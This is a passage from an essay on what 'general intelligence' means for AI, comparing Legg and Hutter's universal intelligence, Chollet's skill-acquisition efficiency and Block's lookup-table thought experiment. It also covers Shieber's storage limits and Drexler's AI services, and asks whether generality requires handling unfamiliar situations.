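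The same page compares two people who have moved to a new town. Alice memorises the routes she needs, while Beth learns the map. Alice may be faster on her own routes, but she will struggle to drive somewhere new without directions. If Alice memorised a thousand routes, an examiner who tested only those routes could not tell her from Beth. Doing well on many tasks is therefore weak evidence of adaptability when the examiner doesn't know what the system has practised.

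How much the two senses differ in practice depends on how long the system has to learn. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, who knows more but may learn more slowly. They reason that solving a hard problem immediately mostly takes experience, while solving it eventually may only require trying a vast number of possibilities. In their view, intelligence is the ability to learn as quickly as the problem allows.

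### Reward across every computable environment

Legg and Hutter collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and looked for common features. Several of these definitions mention novelty explicitly. W. V. Bingham, for example, defined intelligence as the ability of an organism "to solve new problems". Legg and Hutter condensed the collection into one sentence, which defines intelligence as how well an agent can reach its goals across many different environments. The sentence omits the word "new", but they explain that the emphasis on learning and adaptation implies situations that nobody could have anticipated.

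They then turned the sentence into a formula. An agent π and an environment μ take turns, with the environment sending an observation and a reward and the agent replying with an action. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will come up, earning a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess 1. If they are heavily biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

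V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments in which the total can never exceed 1, so that no single environment swamps the rest. They also require a computer to be able to calculate the probabilities by which the environment behaves, which still leaves infinitely many environments. The agent's *universal intelligence* is a weighted sum over all of them:

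Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every computable environment μ

K(μ), the complexity of the environment, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts for about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should expect 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

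Under this measure, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, has very little intelligence. It gets a high reward in one environment, chess, which has a small weight because it is fairly complex, and it fails in nearly all others. It scores lower than a crude learner that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation and usually repeats that action, because the learner gets some reward in almost every environment.

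The formula contains no training set, so it doesn't distinguish between environments the agent has met and those it hasn't. The agent still faces novelty, because it starts each environment with a blank history and isn't told which environment it is in. It can't know that the coins are biased until it has seen some tosses. To score highly, an agent therefore has to adapt to its circumstances as it goes along.

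However, the environment need not be new to the agent's builder. Suppose an agent is just a list of what to do after each possible history. The weights add up to at most 1, and so does the reward in each environment, so nearly all of any agent's score comes from a finite number of environments and moves. A long enough list can therefore score arbitrarily close to AIXI, the theoretical agent that Legg and Hutter prove to be the best possible. Nobody could compute or store such a list, but an agent that used it would count as extremely intelligent even though its builder had settled every reaction in advance, including when to stop guessing 1 in the coin game.

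### Skill in relation to preparation

Chollet objects to measuring skill alone because developers can raise it just by adding training data. He describes a table that stores situations with the right response to each, and answers a new situation by looking up the most similar stored one. With enough stored situations, the table can play any video game at any level, but more data never improves its ability to go beyond what it has stored. His real-world example is OpenAI Five, a program that trained on 45,000 years' worth of play of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

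He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, relative to what it knew at the start, what it experienced, and how far the test departs from the training. Each task contributes roughly this amount:

value of the task × skill reached × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

The last three terms are measured against the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough. Suppose this program is 1,000 bits long. If the learner's starting knowledge would save 200 of those bits, its *priors* are 0.2. If training gives it another 600 relevant bits, its *experience* is 0.6. *Generalisation difficulty* is the share of the program still missing given both the learner's initial state and the simplest rule that fits the training cases perfectly. If 400 bits are missing, the difficulty is 0.4, and the ratio is 0.4/(0.2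 + 0.6), or 0.5. A slower learner that needs the same training information three times has an experience of 1.8, so its ratio is only 0.2.

If the simplest rule that fits the training cases also does well enough in the test, generalisation difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the score. Unlike universal intelligence, the formula therefore counts only tasks whose test requires something beyond the training.

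The two measures can also rank systems differently. Suppose one system has studied every medical textbook, another has worked out equally good medicine from a handful of cases, and from now on both would behave identically in every environment. Legg and Hutter would give them the same score because their formula depends only on behaviour. Chollet would rate the second system as more intelligent because it learned from less data. The difference matters to someone choosing which system to train next on a disease with few recorded cases, but not to someone who only wants a diagnosis.

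### Levels of generalisation, and new to whom

Chollet distinguishes three levels of generalisation:

- *Local generalisation*, or robustness, is handling new points from a known distribution after training on a dense sample of it. Reading scans from held-back patients at the training hospital is an example.
- *Broad generalisation*, or flexibility, is handling a wide category of related tasks without further human help, including situations that the system's creators could not have foreseen. His example is a robot that can enter any kitchen and make a cup of coffee.
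- *Extreme generalisation* is handling entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with anything the system has met. He knows of no examples except humans and possibly other intelligent animals.

He uses "generality" for extreme generalisation across the range of tasks that fall within human experience.

These levels do not match the distinction between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data. Blurred X-rays come from a different distribution than sharp ones, but if the developers anticipated the blur, Chollet counts handling it as local generalisation. A system reaches the next level when it handles situations that nobody planned for.

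This raises a second question about who a situation must be new to. *System-centric generalisation* is success in situations new to the system, while *developer-aware generalisation* is success in situations new to both the system and its developers. In the 1960s Thomas Evans wrote a program that solved geometric analogies like those in intelligence tests. A puzzle could be new to the program, but Evans had studied that kind of puzzle and coded a method for solving it. Chollet concludes that in such cases the developer solves the test and the program only carries out the developer's solution.

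Learning systems can have the same problem. CoinRun, a video game for testing them, produces new levels for each test, but developers can use the level generator to make as many practice levels as they like. Chollet makes a similar complaint about benchmarks that combine many tasks. If developers know the tasks in advance, they can prepare for each one, so adding tasks makes a test broader but doesn't make it measure adaptation. He published a set of puzzles called ARC alongside his definition to avoid this problem.

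In 2019 Chollet judged from the evidence that deep learning systems were at the local level, though he allowed that later methods derived from them might do better. His developer-aware category has since become harder to apply. He had in mind developers who know what they have built into a system, but nobody has read all the text used to train a large language model. A puzzle that is new to every developer may have appeared many times in the model's training data. Such a puzzle is new in neither of Chollet's senses, and the developers may not realise it.

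### Generality as spread over difficulty

Everyday talk of "general intelligence" mixes up how much a system can do with how evenly it can do it. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, use a way of separating the two that they credit to Hernández-Orallo and colleagues. It starts by giving each task a difficulty h, for instance according to the resources needed to solve it. The function ψ(h) is the share of tasks of difficulty h that the system solves. Its *capability* Ψ is the area under this curve, and its *spread* is

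S = √(2M − Ψ²), where M is the area under the curve h × ψ(h)

Generality is 1/S, where S is the spread, so less spread means more generality. Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10 and a test has equally many tasks at every level. System A solves everything below 5 and nothing above it. System B solves half the tasks at every level, perhaps because it can do every task in half the subjects and none in the others. System C solves everything above 5 and nothing below it. All three score 50 per cent on average and have a capability of 5, but their spreads are 0 for A, 5 for B and 7.1 for C.

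A is perfectly general in this sense, despite its modest capability. It doesn't fail on any easy tasks, so anyone who knows a task's difficulty can predict whether A will solve it. The calculation doesn't account for novelty, so the spread would be 0 whether A had learned to solve its tasks from three examples each or had memorised every answer.

Dhar and colleagues print a different formula for spread. It measures how far a system's successes lie from their average difficulty and leaves out the easier tasks the system fails. A specialist that solves only tasks of difficulty 9 to 10 gets a spread of 0.29, while a system that solves everything from 0 to 10 gets 9.1. Because a lower spread means greater generality, the specialist comes out about thirty times as general, which is almost certainly not what they intended. The formula above gives 4.2 for the specialist and 0 for the other system.

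### The case for evaluating generality instead of intelligence

Dhar and colleagues' larger argument, which doesn't depend on that formula, is that researchers should ask how well a model performs across tasks instead of how intelligent it is. They argue that intelligence has no agreed definition and that scores on tests of it are a poor guide to usefulness. They compared language models' results on ARC with their results on LMArena, a benchmark of human preferences, and on tests of practical tasks. Models that did better on ARC were not reliably better on the others. This is a fair reason not to choose a product by its ARC score, but it is weaker evidence about intelligence, since people's preferences may be a poor measure of that too.

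They divide the usual approach into three assumptions. *Generality* is the aim of building systems that do many tasks, *stability* is the belief that some fixed set of tasks captures what matters, and *realism* is the belief that a single underlying trait called intelligence explains success. They want to keep generality and drop the other two. If performance on different tasks is correlated because the tasks overlap, they see no need to posit a trait behind it. They define a model's generality as its expected performance on a task drawn at random from the environment in which people will use it:

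E_G(M) = E[f_M(t)], where t is a random task and f_M(t) is the model's score on it, from 0 to 1

To show that generality doesn't need the other assumptions, they imagine engineers building robots for handball, badminton and polo. One engineer decides that only handball and badminton count, and his robot fails at polo. Another looks for an "athletic intelligence" behind all three sports, but no such thing exists because the sports' demands are incompatible. A third optimises for average performance across the three and succeeds. This robot does well at polo because its engineer prepared it for polo, so the example supports preparing for more tasks but doesn't show that the robot could take up a fourth sport.

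Dhar and colleagues state that by generality they mean observed performance across environments, not generalisation in the learning-theory sense. A model could therefore get a perfect score without being tested on an unfamiliar task. They also argue that an average doesn't show whether a system fails on trivial tasks or on the hardest ones. This argument is an objection to their own definition and a reason to report the spread of scores as well as the average.

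Estimating E_G is harder than they suggest. Part of the error shrinks only as the number of tasks grows, so more items per task can't make up for too few tasks. An earlier line of their derivation includes this term, but they drop it and claim that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nm) for n tasks with m items each. With ten randomly chosen tasks, the margin of error guaranteed by Hoeffding's inequality at 95 per cent confidence is 43 percentage points, even if each task has a million questions. The calculation also assumes a random sample of tasks, and there is no register of tasks to draw one from.

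### Whether human intelligence is general

Several of these researchers doubt that human intelligence, the usual model of general intelligence, is very general. Legg and Hutter point out that much of the brain is devoted to information from the human sense organs. They suspect that humans might not score much higher than some learning algorithms on their measure, though they say this is hard to know without experiments.

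Chollet compares intelligence with physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and climb well, so one could speak of a general factor of fitness, but even the fittest person can't function on the surface of Venus. He argues that human thinking has similar limits. People are good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, but when asked to find the longest route instead, they do worse than a crude rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. They can pack shapes together in two dimensions, struggle in three and can't do it in four.

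Chollet also considers whether any intelligence could be universal. According to the No Free Lunch theorem, all optimisation algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so an algorithm can do better on some problems only by doing worse on others. Chollet notes that this does not settle the question, since possible problems don't all occur equally often in our universe. He instead bases his conclusion that human intelligence is specialised on how it evolved and on the failures just described.

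*Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* is more favourable to the concept. A falcon would drown in the sea and a whale can't fly, but humans have flown faster than the falcon and dived deeper than the whale in machines they designed, even though our ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear. The page grants that humans can't learn some things, such as playing chess as well as the best programs, but it calls human learning immensely more general than Deep Blue.

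Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, use the deep sea to argue the opposite, listing it with interstellar space and the centre of a star as places where almost all human plans would fail. Both observations are correct. A person suddenly placed on the ocean floor will die, but a civilisation with a few centuries to work on the problem will build a submarine. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are describing breadth, meaning what people can do in an environment as they are now, while the website is describing what people can become able to do, including through tools and cooperation. Chollet accepts that groups and external aids make humans more general, but he considers the gain incremental and still far from universality.

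The dispute is partly about which sense of "general" to use. Humans are narrow if the standard is immediate competence in every conceivable environment, but remarkably general if the standard is how far the tasks they have learned go beyond those that shaped their evolution. These two claims are compatible, and a machine could also be general by one standard and specialised by the other.

### Objections to a single scale

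Chilson and Schwitzgebel regard general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many goals in many environments. They think any weighting of these goals and environments would be arbitrary, so they reject ranking all intelligent systems on a line from less to more intelligent. A system might score 3.56 on one model of intelligence and very differently on another that is about as plausible.

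They find the common practice of comparing AI with humans no better. They quote a 2025 statement from Google DeepMind that describes artificial general intelligence as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". But people have changed their minds about which tasks matter whenever machines mastered one, as happened with chess. A standard based on what humans do well also gives little weight to what they do badly, such as reasoning about abstract propositions.

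Legg and Hutter hoped to avoid this by weighting environments by their simplicity, but the weights depend on the programming language used to measure program length. They reply that switching languages changes any length by at most a fixed number of bits, and that this number is small for reasonable languages. But even small differences matter because the weights are powers of two. If switching languages adds ten bits to the description of one environment and none to another, their relative weights change by a factor of 1,024. The measure of spread has a similar problem because somebody has to decide which tasks are difficult, and a task such as multiplying ten-digit numbers is hard for people but trivial for a calculator.

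Some comparisons are still possible. If one system does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some, it scores higher under any choice of positive weights. Legg and Hutter's comparisons of simple learners are mostly of this kind. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess programs are narrower than humans by almost any plausible measure. But when systems have different strengths, their ranking can depend on the weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence" of this sort, with superhuman abilities alongside errors that few people would make.

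If they are right, a failure in one unfamiliar situation is weak evidence against a system's generality. They note that it would be unfair to call a language model unintelligent because its server stops working in a desert without electricity. An examiner has to decide which situations are relevant, and Chollet makes this choice openly. He agrees that general intelligence is a matter of degree and depends on a range of tasks, but he argues that human tasks are the only range researchers can meaningfully assess at present. This practical argument mostly doesn't answer the objection that the choice is arbitrary.

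Nobody has a good account of how generality works. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?* says there is no "mature formal theory" of it, and mentions Legg and Hutter's 2007 definition of universal intelligence only in a note. Legg and Hutter's formula and Chollet's are both precise, but they rely on the length of the shortest program that produces a given result, which no algorithm can compute in general. They also describe what a general system would achieve without explaining what inside the system makes it general.

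### Which definitions mention the unfamiliar

The table sorts the definitions by whether a system must handle something unfamiliar to satisfy them. "By wording" means the definition or its formula refers to new tasks or situations. "By implication" means the definition requires learning or adjustment without referring to new tasks or situations. "Not at all" means a system could satisfy the definition on tasks it was fully prepared for.

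| Definition | Must the system handle the unfamiliar? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Minsky's definition of AI | Not at all | A separate routine for each known task is enough |
| McCarthy's, in paraphrase | By wording | The machine has never seen the tasks |
| Bingham's definition of intelligence | By wording | The problems are new |
| Universal intelligence, Legg and Hutter | By implication | The agent has to find out which environment it is in, though its maker may know them all |
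| Skill-acquisition efficiency, Chollet | By wording | A task adds nothing if the simplest training rule already passes the test |
| Low spread over difficulty | Not at all | Memorised and newly learned successes count equally |
| Average performance across tasks, Dhar and colleagues | Not at all | Every task may be one that the developers prepared for |
| Many goals in many environments, Chilson and Schwitzgebel | Not at all | The definition asks for range and doesn't say how the system acquired it |
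| Human level at most cognitive tasks, Google DeepMind | Not at all, unless learning new tasks is one of the tasks | The comparison is with what humans can do |
| Range of environments a system can learn to handle, *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* | By implication | It judges a system by how much it learns and not by how much it knows |

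## Whether generality requires handling the unfamiliar

In the adaptation sense of "general", a system has to cope with unfamiliar tasks by definition. The breadth sense contains no such requirement, so anyone who thinks that a broadly competent system must also handle the unfamiliar needs an argument. The usual one starts from the size of the world:

1. A general system must act well over a very large range of situations.
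2. No finite system can store a response to each of them.
3. So a general system must respond well to situations it never met.
4. So generality requires handling the unfamiliar.

The claim about storage has to be that the list is too long for any memory that could exist, since any finite list fits into some finite memory. It also matters that nobody knows in advance which situations will come up. A lifetime of conversation, perhaps a billion words, fits on a memory stick, and a builder who could foresee it would only have to store one side of it. Without that foresight, the builder has to cover everything people might say.

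### How many sentences there are

Language provides an easy count. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the number of 20-word strings is

10,000^20 = (10^4)^20 = 10^80

Nearly all of these are gibberish, but even if only one in 10^40 made sense, there would be 10^40 meaningful strings. A computer that wrote a billion responses per second would need about 23 trillion times the age of the universe to answer each one once. Training examples couldn't cover them either. A training text of 100 trillion words has at most 10^14 runs of 20 words, so it contains at most one in 10^26 of the meaningful strings.

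The fraction "one in 10^40" is a guess, and it probably leaves too many strings. The philosopher Ned Block cites an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10^15 of them make sense (*Psychologism and Behaviorism*, 1981). If he is right, a table with one reply to each of those 10^15 sentences is feasible. It would take up roughly 100 petabytes, which a large data centre can hold. All eight billion people alive could write it in about nine months if each wrote one reply a minute for eight hours a day.

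Conversations, rather than single sentences, therefore establish the claim about storage. The right reply to "Why?" depends on what came before it, so the table must have an entry for every possible history. With 10^15 possible sentences, three remarks by the other speaker give 10^45 histories. The hundred or so sentences of an hour's conversation give 10^1500, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is about 10^80. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) counts 10^400 possible conversations of 100 words, including nonsensical ones.

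A system that does well in open-ended conversation must therefore use the same rule for many cases. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so doesn't contain the answer to 13 × 12. The instructions for the method children learn at school fit on a page, and they can be used to work out that answer and every other product.

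### A machine that looks up every reply

Block nevertheless imagines a machine that has the whole table. He is arguing against a view inspired by Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. According to this view, anything that can respond sensibly to whatever people type is intelligent.

In the thought experiment, a huge team of programmers lists every possible hour-long typed conversation in which at least one side makes sense throughout. The programmers might model that side on Block's Aunt Bertha. The judge types sentence A. The machine finds all the conversations on its list that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C and types the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on until the hour is up.

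This machine's table already covers every conversation possible within that hour, so the machine never handles a new case. Yet it can talk about anything, which makes it general in the breadth sense, at least in typed conversation. Block extends the idea to a robot. If the senses deliver only finitely many distinct signals in a given time, a table could also cover everything a person might see, hear and do. Breadth therefore doesn't logically entail handling anything new.

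Block says that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that all the intelligence it exhibits belongs to its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of the pun. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. But he thinks the machine is unintelligent because its information processing is elementary, not merely because it borrows its replies. An identical machine that came about by cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

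*Behaviorism and psychologism* agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. Neither account gives a reason to doubt the machine's breadth, so denying that it is general requires a further condition about how a general system arrives at its answers.

Block answers the objection that nobody could build the machine by saying that it only has to be logically possible, because his opponents were making a claim about the concept of intelligence. His answer works against a definition of intelligence, but it doesn't show what real systems must be able to do.

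He also suggests ways to shrink the table. Using Basic English, a simplified form of the language, would limit the vocabulary to 850 words. Storing the conversations as a branching tree would avoid repeating shared openings. A machine that only had to converse as well as a bored and distracted person could combine a fairly small tree with some stock tricks. Block concedes that such savings only postpone the combinatorial explosion, since the point of the machine is "to substitute memory for intelligence". If the judge contributes half of the hundred sentences and has 10^15 to choose from each time, even the tree needs about 10^750 branches.

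### How large a table could be

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, calculates how long a conversation must be for no physically possible lookup table to cover it. He grants that Block's machine is conceivable, but asks only what a judge may conclude about machines small enough to exist in the universe.

A judge can hold only a small number of conversations, so he must infer from them how a machine would do in the rest. Suppose a machine can respond sensibly in at most half of all possible conversations, and the judge picks k of them at random. The probability that the machine responds sensibly in more than three quarters of this sample is below e^(−k/16). For 100 conversations that is about 1 in 500, and for 1,000 it is about 1 in 10^27. A machine that exceeds three quarters can therefore almost certainly handle more than half of all possible conversations. To do this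 by memory alone, it would need a table at least half the size of one that covered every possible conversation.

Shieber then estimates how much the universe can store. He allows one bit for every cube with sides of 10^−35 metres, because storing anything on a smaller scale would take so much energy that the region would collapse into a black hole. The part of the universe that could have affected us has a volume of less than 10^79 cubic metres, so it holds at most 10^184 bits, which he rounds up to 10^200. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible conversations, so the table no longer fits once conversations are longer than about log₂(10^200) bits, or roughly 670.

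English carries about one bit per character, or five per word. The limit is therefore around 140 words, which takes less than a minute to say. More recent physics lowers the storage estimate to about 10^120 bits, which makes the limit shorter still. Even if the universe could hold 10^1200 bits, a conversation of 800 words would be enough. (At five bits per word, 20 words carry 100 bits, and 2^100 is about 10^30, which agrees with Miller's estimate. The guess of 10^40 meaningful strings may thus be ten billion times too high, but the number is still far too large for any training text to cover.)

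A real machine that passes many random, open-ended conversations of a minute or more is therefore not a table of stored conversations. Shieber claims no more than this. His argument answers Block's objection to the Turing test, but some other unintelligent machine might still pass. A program that treats "hi" and "hello" as the same greeting already saves some space, and the calculation doesn't establish how clever its other ways of saving space must be.

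The result also depends on the judge being free to ask anything. Shieber warns that a fairly small table could be enough for a "cooked demo", in which the questioner keeps to topics he knows the machine can handle.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) remarks that GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, can seem to philosophers like "a thought experiment come to life". No language model is large enough to be Block's table, but a model may still retrieve some answers from memory. *Representation in large language models* mentions findings that large models can encode individual training examples. We can therefore know that a system must go beyond its stored cases in general without knowing whether it did so for a particular answer.

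### From unseen to unfamiliar

The argument so far supports the fairly modest conclusion that a general system of feasible size must respond well to situations it has never met. Its last step replaces "never met" with "unfamiliar", which the count of sentences doesn't justify.

Suppose a source produces each of 10^40 meaningful strings with equal probability, and a system is trained on 10^14 draws and tested on new ones. The chance that a given test string appears in the training set is at most 1 in 10^26, so practically every test item is unseen. But the i.i.d. assumption holds exactly, so a good score, like a good score on new scans from the hospital that supplied the training data, would provide no evidence about how the system performs when the source changes.

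Handling unseen inputs can be very easy. A thermostat that switches on the heating below 19 degrees has probably never received a reading of 17.38251 degrees, but it responds correctly. A system with a huge number of possible inputs needs rules that cover many cases, but those cases may differ very little from one another.

Shieber's argument has the same limit, because his judge samples conversations from a fixed set. A good result therefore supports conclusions only about other conversations from that set. A judge who had sampled the topics of 2007 could have concluded that a machine could discuss most of what people talked about that year, but not that it could discuss topics that arose later.

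The argument needs an extra premise to reach its conclusion. The premise is that a general system will at some point face conditions different from those it learned in, either because the world has changed or because its own actions have led it somewhere new, and that it must do well in those conditions too.

### Whether conditions will change

Not every change in the world demands much of a system. Block considers a judge who asks the machine about events in the Middle East that happened after the programmers finished its table. Block replies that a system can be intelligent without knowing the news, and that the programmers could imitate an intelligent Robinson Crusoe who has heard nothing for twenty-five years.

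That is a good reply, since missing the news doesn't make a question unfamiliar in kind, as the prime minister example showed. A change is more demanding when it turns a good rule into a bad one. Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right in 1967. A Swedish Crusoe who came home after that would still look right first before crossing, which could get him killed.

Some subjects, such as the rules of chess and the facts of arithmetic, hardly change, and a system that dealt only with such subjects might never need to handle more than unseen cases. But a general system covers many kinds of task, and the conditions for some of them will change. If it can't cope with any of these changes, it will gradually lose the breadth that made it general.

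The premise about the system's own actions can hold even if the world stays the same. Suppose a car learns to steer from recordings of careful drivers. They stay in the middle of the lane, so the recordings hardly ever show the view from the verge. Once the car makes a small mistake and drifts towards the verge, it faces a view its training barely covered, which makes another mistake more likely.

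Suppose this car makes one bad decision in every thousand while it is in the middle of the lane. If it recovers from each mistake straight away, a trip of 1,000 decisions will contain one bad decision on average. If it never recovers from its first mistake and every later decision is also bad, the average is 368.

Developers can reduce this problem by letting the system practise. A self-driving car trained in a simulator will drift towards the verge many times, so the verge becomes part of its training distribution. The premise therefore matters most for systems that act over long periods in surroundings where nobody can simulate all the consequences, and matters little for systems that answer isolated questions.

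With the extra premise, the argument supports the narrower conclusion that a system must handle some cases from outside its training distribution if it is to stay broadly competent while acting in a changing world. It can't be expected to handle all of them. For example, nobody who had seen only adult scans could reliably interpret the pale shadow on an infant's X-ray. In such a case, the most one can ask of a system is that it notice the problem and look for the missing information.

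### Learning a new board game

At a friend's house, a woman learns a board game she has never played. After ten minutes of explanation and a practice round, she plays passably. It is hard to say how unfamiliar the game is to her, although this looks like a clear case of using general intelligence to cope with something unfamiliar.

Suppose a game has ten features, such as how the pieces move, what the dice do and how a player wins, and someone knows ten versions of each. These combine into 10^10 possible games. If she has played fifty of them, almost all the games are new to her, but all their parts are familiar. On this description, learning a new game is a bit like understanding a new sentence made of words she knows.

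However, knowing the parts doesn't mean knowing how they work together. In shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. A chess player can understand this rule in seconds, but part of the strategy that follows from it is new. Chess players who are ahead like to exchange pieces because this simplifies the game, but exchanges don't simplify shogi in the same way because the pieces can come back.

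Other games depart further from what players are used to. In the video game *Baba Is You*, the rules of each level appear as words on blocks, and the player changes them by pushing the blocks. Breaking up the phrase "wall is stop", for instance, lets her walk through walls. Experience with other games still helps, but the habit of treating the rules as fixed gets in the way.

The answer also depends on whether the task is playing this particular game or learning a game from an explanation. The woman has never played this game, but she may have learned fifty others from somebody's explanation, in which case learning a game is familiar to her. A language model that receives the rules in its prompt may be in a similar position. The game can be new to it even if its training text contains thousands of rulebooks and commentaries on games.

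People can therefore use the board game to support either side, especially if they choose the description after seeing the result. If "inside the training distribution" covers everything that anyone could assemble from the training examples, however abstractly, then almost nothing is outside it. Any success can be explained as recombination and any failure as unfamiliarity, so no result could disprove the claim that a system succeeds only inside its distribution. To test that claim, a researcher has to specify the parts and the permitted ways of combining them beforehand, and predict which games the system will fail to learn.

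Calling something a recombination also doesn't make it trivial. If a situation had nothing in common with a person's experience, she would have no reason to prefer one response to another. Anyone who handles a new situation well is therefore using something she already knew. The board game has familiar parts but some unfamiliar strategy, and generality surely requires coping with at least this much novelty. But the example isn't evidence that a general system must also cope with games whose parts are all strange.

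### Broad training and specialised services

One might object that broad enough training leaves little that is unfamiliar, so a system could be general just because its developers had covered nearly everything. This objection has considerable merit, since the more a system's training covers, the less often it has to handle anything unfamiliar. A user who only wants help with common tasks may never notice what the system can't do.

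Even a small share of unfamiliar steps matters in long tasks, though. Suppose training covers all but one in 200 of the steps a system has to take, and a project consists of 500 steps. If the unfamiliar steps occur independently, the chance of meeting at least one is 92 per cent. One such step need not ruin the project if the system notices that something is wrong and finds a way around it. Broad training may well teach it to do this, for instance by showing it many examples of people checking their work. In that case the system still needs the ability to handle the unfamiliar, and broad training is how it acquires that ability.

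In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) proposes *Comprehensive AI Services*, a large collection of systems that each perform particular tasks, in place of the common picture of advanced AI as a single mind that pursues goals like an idealised human decision maker. Research and development is also a set of tasks, so people can automate that too. When a new kind of task comes along, the development services build a new service for it. In his slides for *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler writes that "Automated service development is general intelligence".

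On this picture, no individual service has to be general. A service that reads X-rays can be useless at everything else, as long as another service can build what is missing. This is a good objection to the idea that a single system must handle the unfamiliar on its own, but the collection as a whole still has to handle it. When a task comes up that nobody prepared the collection for, some part of it must detect that no existing service fits, work out what a new one should do, find or generate training data, and check the result.

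Drexler would probably accept this, since he presents the collection as a form of general intelligence, not a replacement for it. In the talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he calls it "a kind of generality" in which agents are products rather than the central element. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), which grew out of several conversations with him, considers the ideas important but remains sceptical of many of his conclusions.

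His report came out a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. In a later review, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he judges that his abstract model fits today's reality quite well, although the technology is very different from anything he anticipated. A single language model now writes programs, translates and answers medical questions, so breadth doesn't always require a separate service for each task. But this doesn't affect his logical point that a collection can be general even if its members are not.

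### Human limits

Humans also fail in situations far from their experience, yet they are the standard example of general intelligence. Chollet observes, for example, that people are poor at finding the longest route through a set of points. Even great discoveries may involve shorter leaps than they seem. Newton and Leibniz developed calculus independently, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, plausibly because most of the necessary ideas were already in circulation. If an invention combines five ideas and only two exist, the inventor has to find the other three and the combination. Once four exist, several people may find the fifth at about the same time.

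If this is right, generality can't require success in all situations, however far they are from experience, or no human would be general. Block makes a similar point about the length of a Turing test. If intelligence were defined as the capacity to keep up a sensible conversation for five hundred years, no human would live long enough to pass. It makes more sense to treat the requirement as a matter of degree and ask how far from its experience a system can go before it fails.

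However, people can get very far from what they know by taking small steps. They got from spears to submarines because each generation learned from the results of the previous one and grew up familiar with what had been new to its parents. A system that can't learn from its own steps would have to make the whole leap at once. Human limits are therefore a good reason not to demand enormous leaps, but not a reason to drop the demand for adaptation.

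### Retraining

Perhaps the system itself doesn't have to adapt if its developers keep retraining it. Block suggests that the programmers could update his machine periodically with the latest news. Developers of language models do something similar when they release new versions trained on more recent text. Between updates, such a model could remain competent at a wide range of tasks with frozen parameters.

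Retraining works when conditions change slowly compared with the time it takes. Suppose developers need 30 days to collect new data and retrain a system. The system is out of date for a tenth of the time if conditions change every 300 days, but it is always out of date if they change every 20 days. Some situations leave no time for retraining, such as when a model has to make its first move in a board game just after the rules are explained, or when a car is drifting towards the verge.

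Retraining also requires someone to obtain evidence about what to do under the new conditions. When a new lung disease appears, doctors may have to work out what it looks like on an X-ray and label several thousand scans before a network can learn to recognise it. The doctors then handle the unfamiliar situation, and the network learns from their answers. As with Drexler's services, the ability to adapt belongs to the whole system of network, doctors and developers.

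By contrast, an automated process that detected its own failures, gathered evidence and retrained the network would adapt without help. It would differ from the woman at the games table mainly in how long it took and how many examples it needed. Needing more examples would make it less intelligent than she is by Chollet's measure, but only in degree.

Language models also make it harder to distinguish retraining from adaptation on the spot, because they can use new information in a prompt without any change to their parameters. A model that reads the rules of an unfamiliar game and then plays it passably has adapted, judging by its play. But it will have to learn the game again in the next conversation unless the surrounding software saves what it worked out.

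## Whether benchmarks only test what training already covers

When a language model gets a high score on a benchmark, sceptics often reply that the questions, or very similar ones, were in its training data. The weak form of this objection is that a benchmark score predicts performance only under conditions like those of training. The strong form is that good scores depend on near-literal matches, so a question the model answers correctly has usually appeared in its training data in almost the same words.

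The theory behind test sets supports the weak form. Under the i.i.d. assumption, a test score estimates how a model will do on further draws from the training distribution. The guarantee doesn't extend to any other distribution, though the model may still do well on one. Of the pneumonia networks, the one trained on NIH scans did only a little worse at Mount Sinai, whereas the one trained on the most lopsided pool did far worse in Indiana. Nobody could have predicted from the internal scores alone which network's performance would drop more.

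The strong form of the claim doesn't follow from the theory. A program could learn to add two ten-digit numbers from a billion random examples. There are 10^20 possible pairs, and only 181 of them agree with a given pair in at least 19 of the 20 digits. The chance that the training set contains such a near match for a given test item is about 1 in 550 million. If the program gets 99 per cent of new sums right, it isn't relying on near-literal matches, even though its training and test items come from the same distribution.

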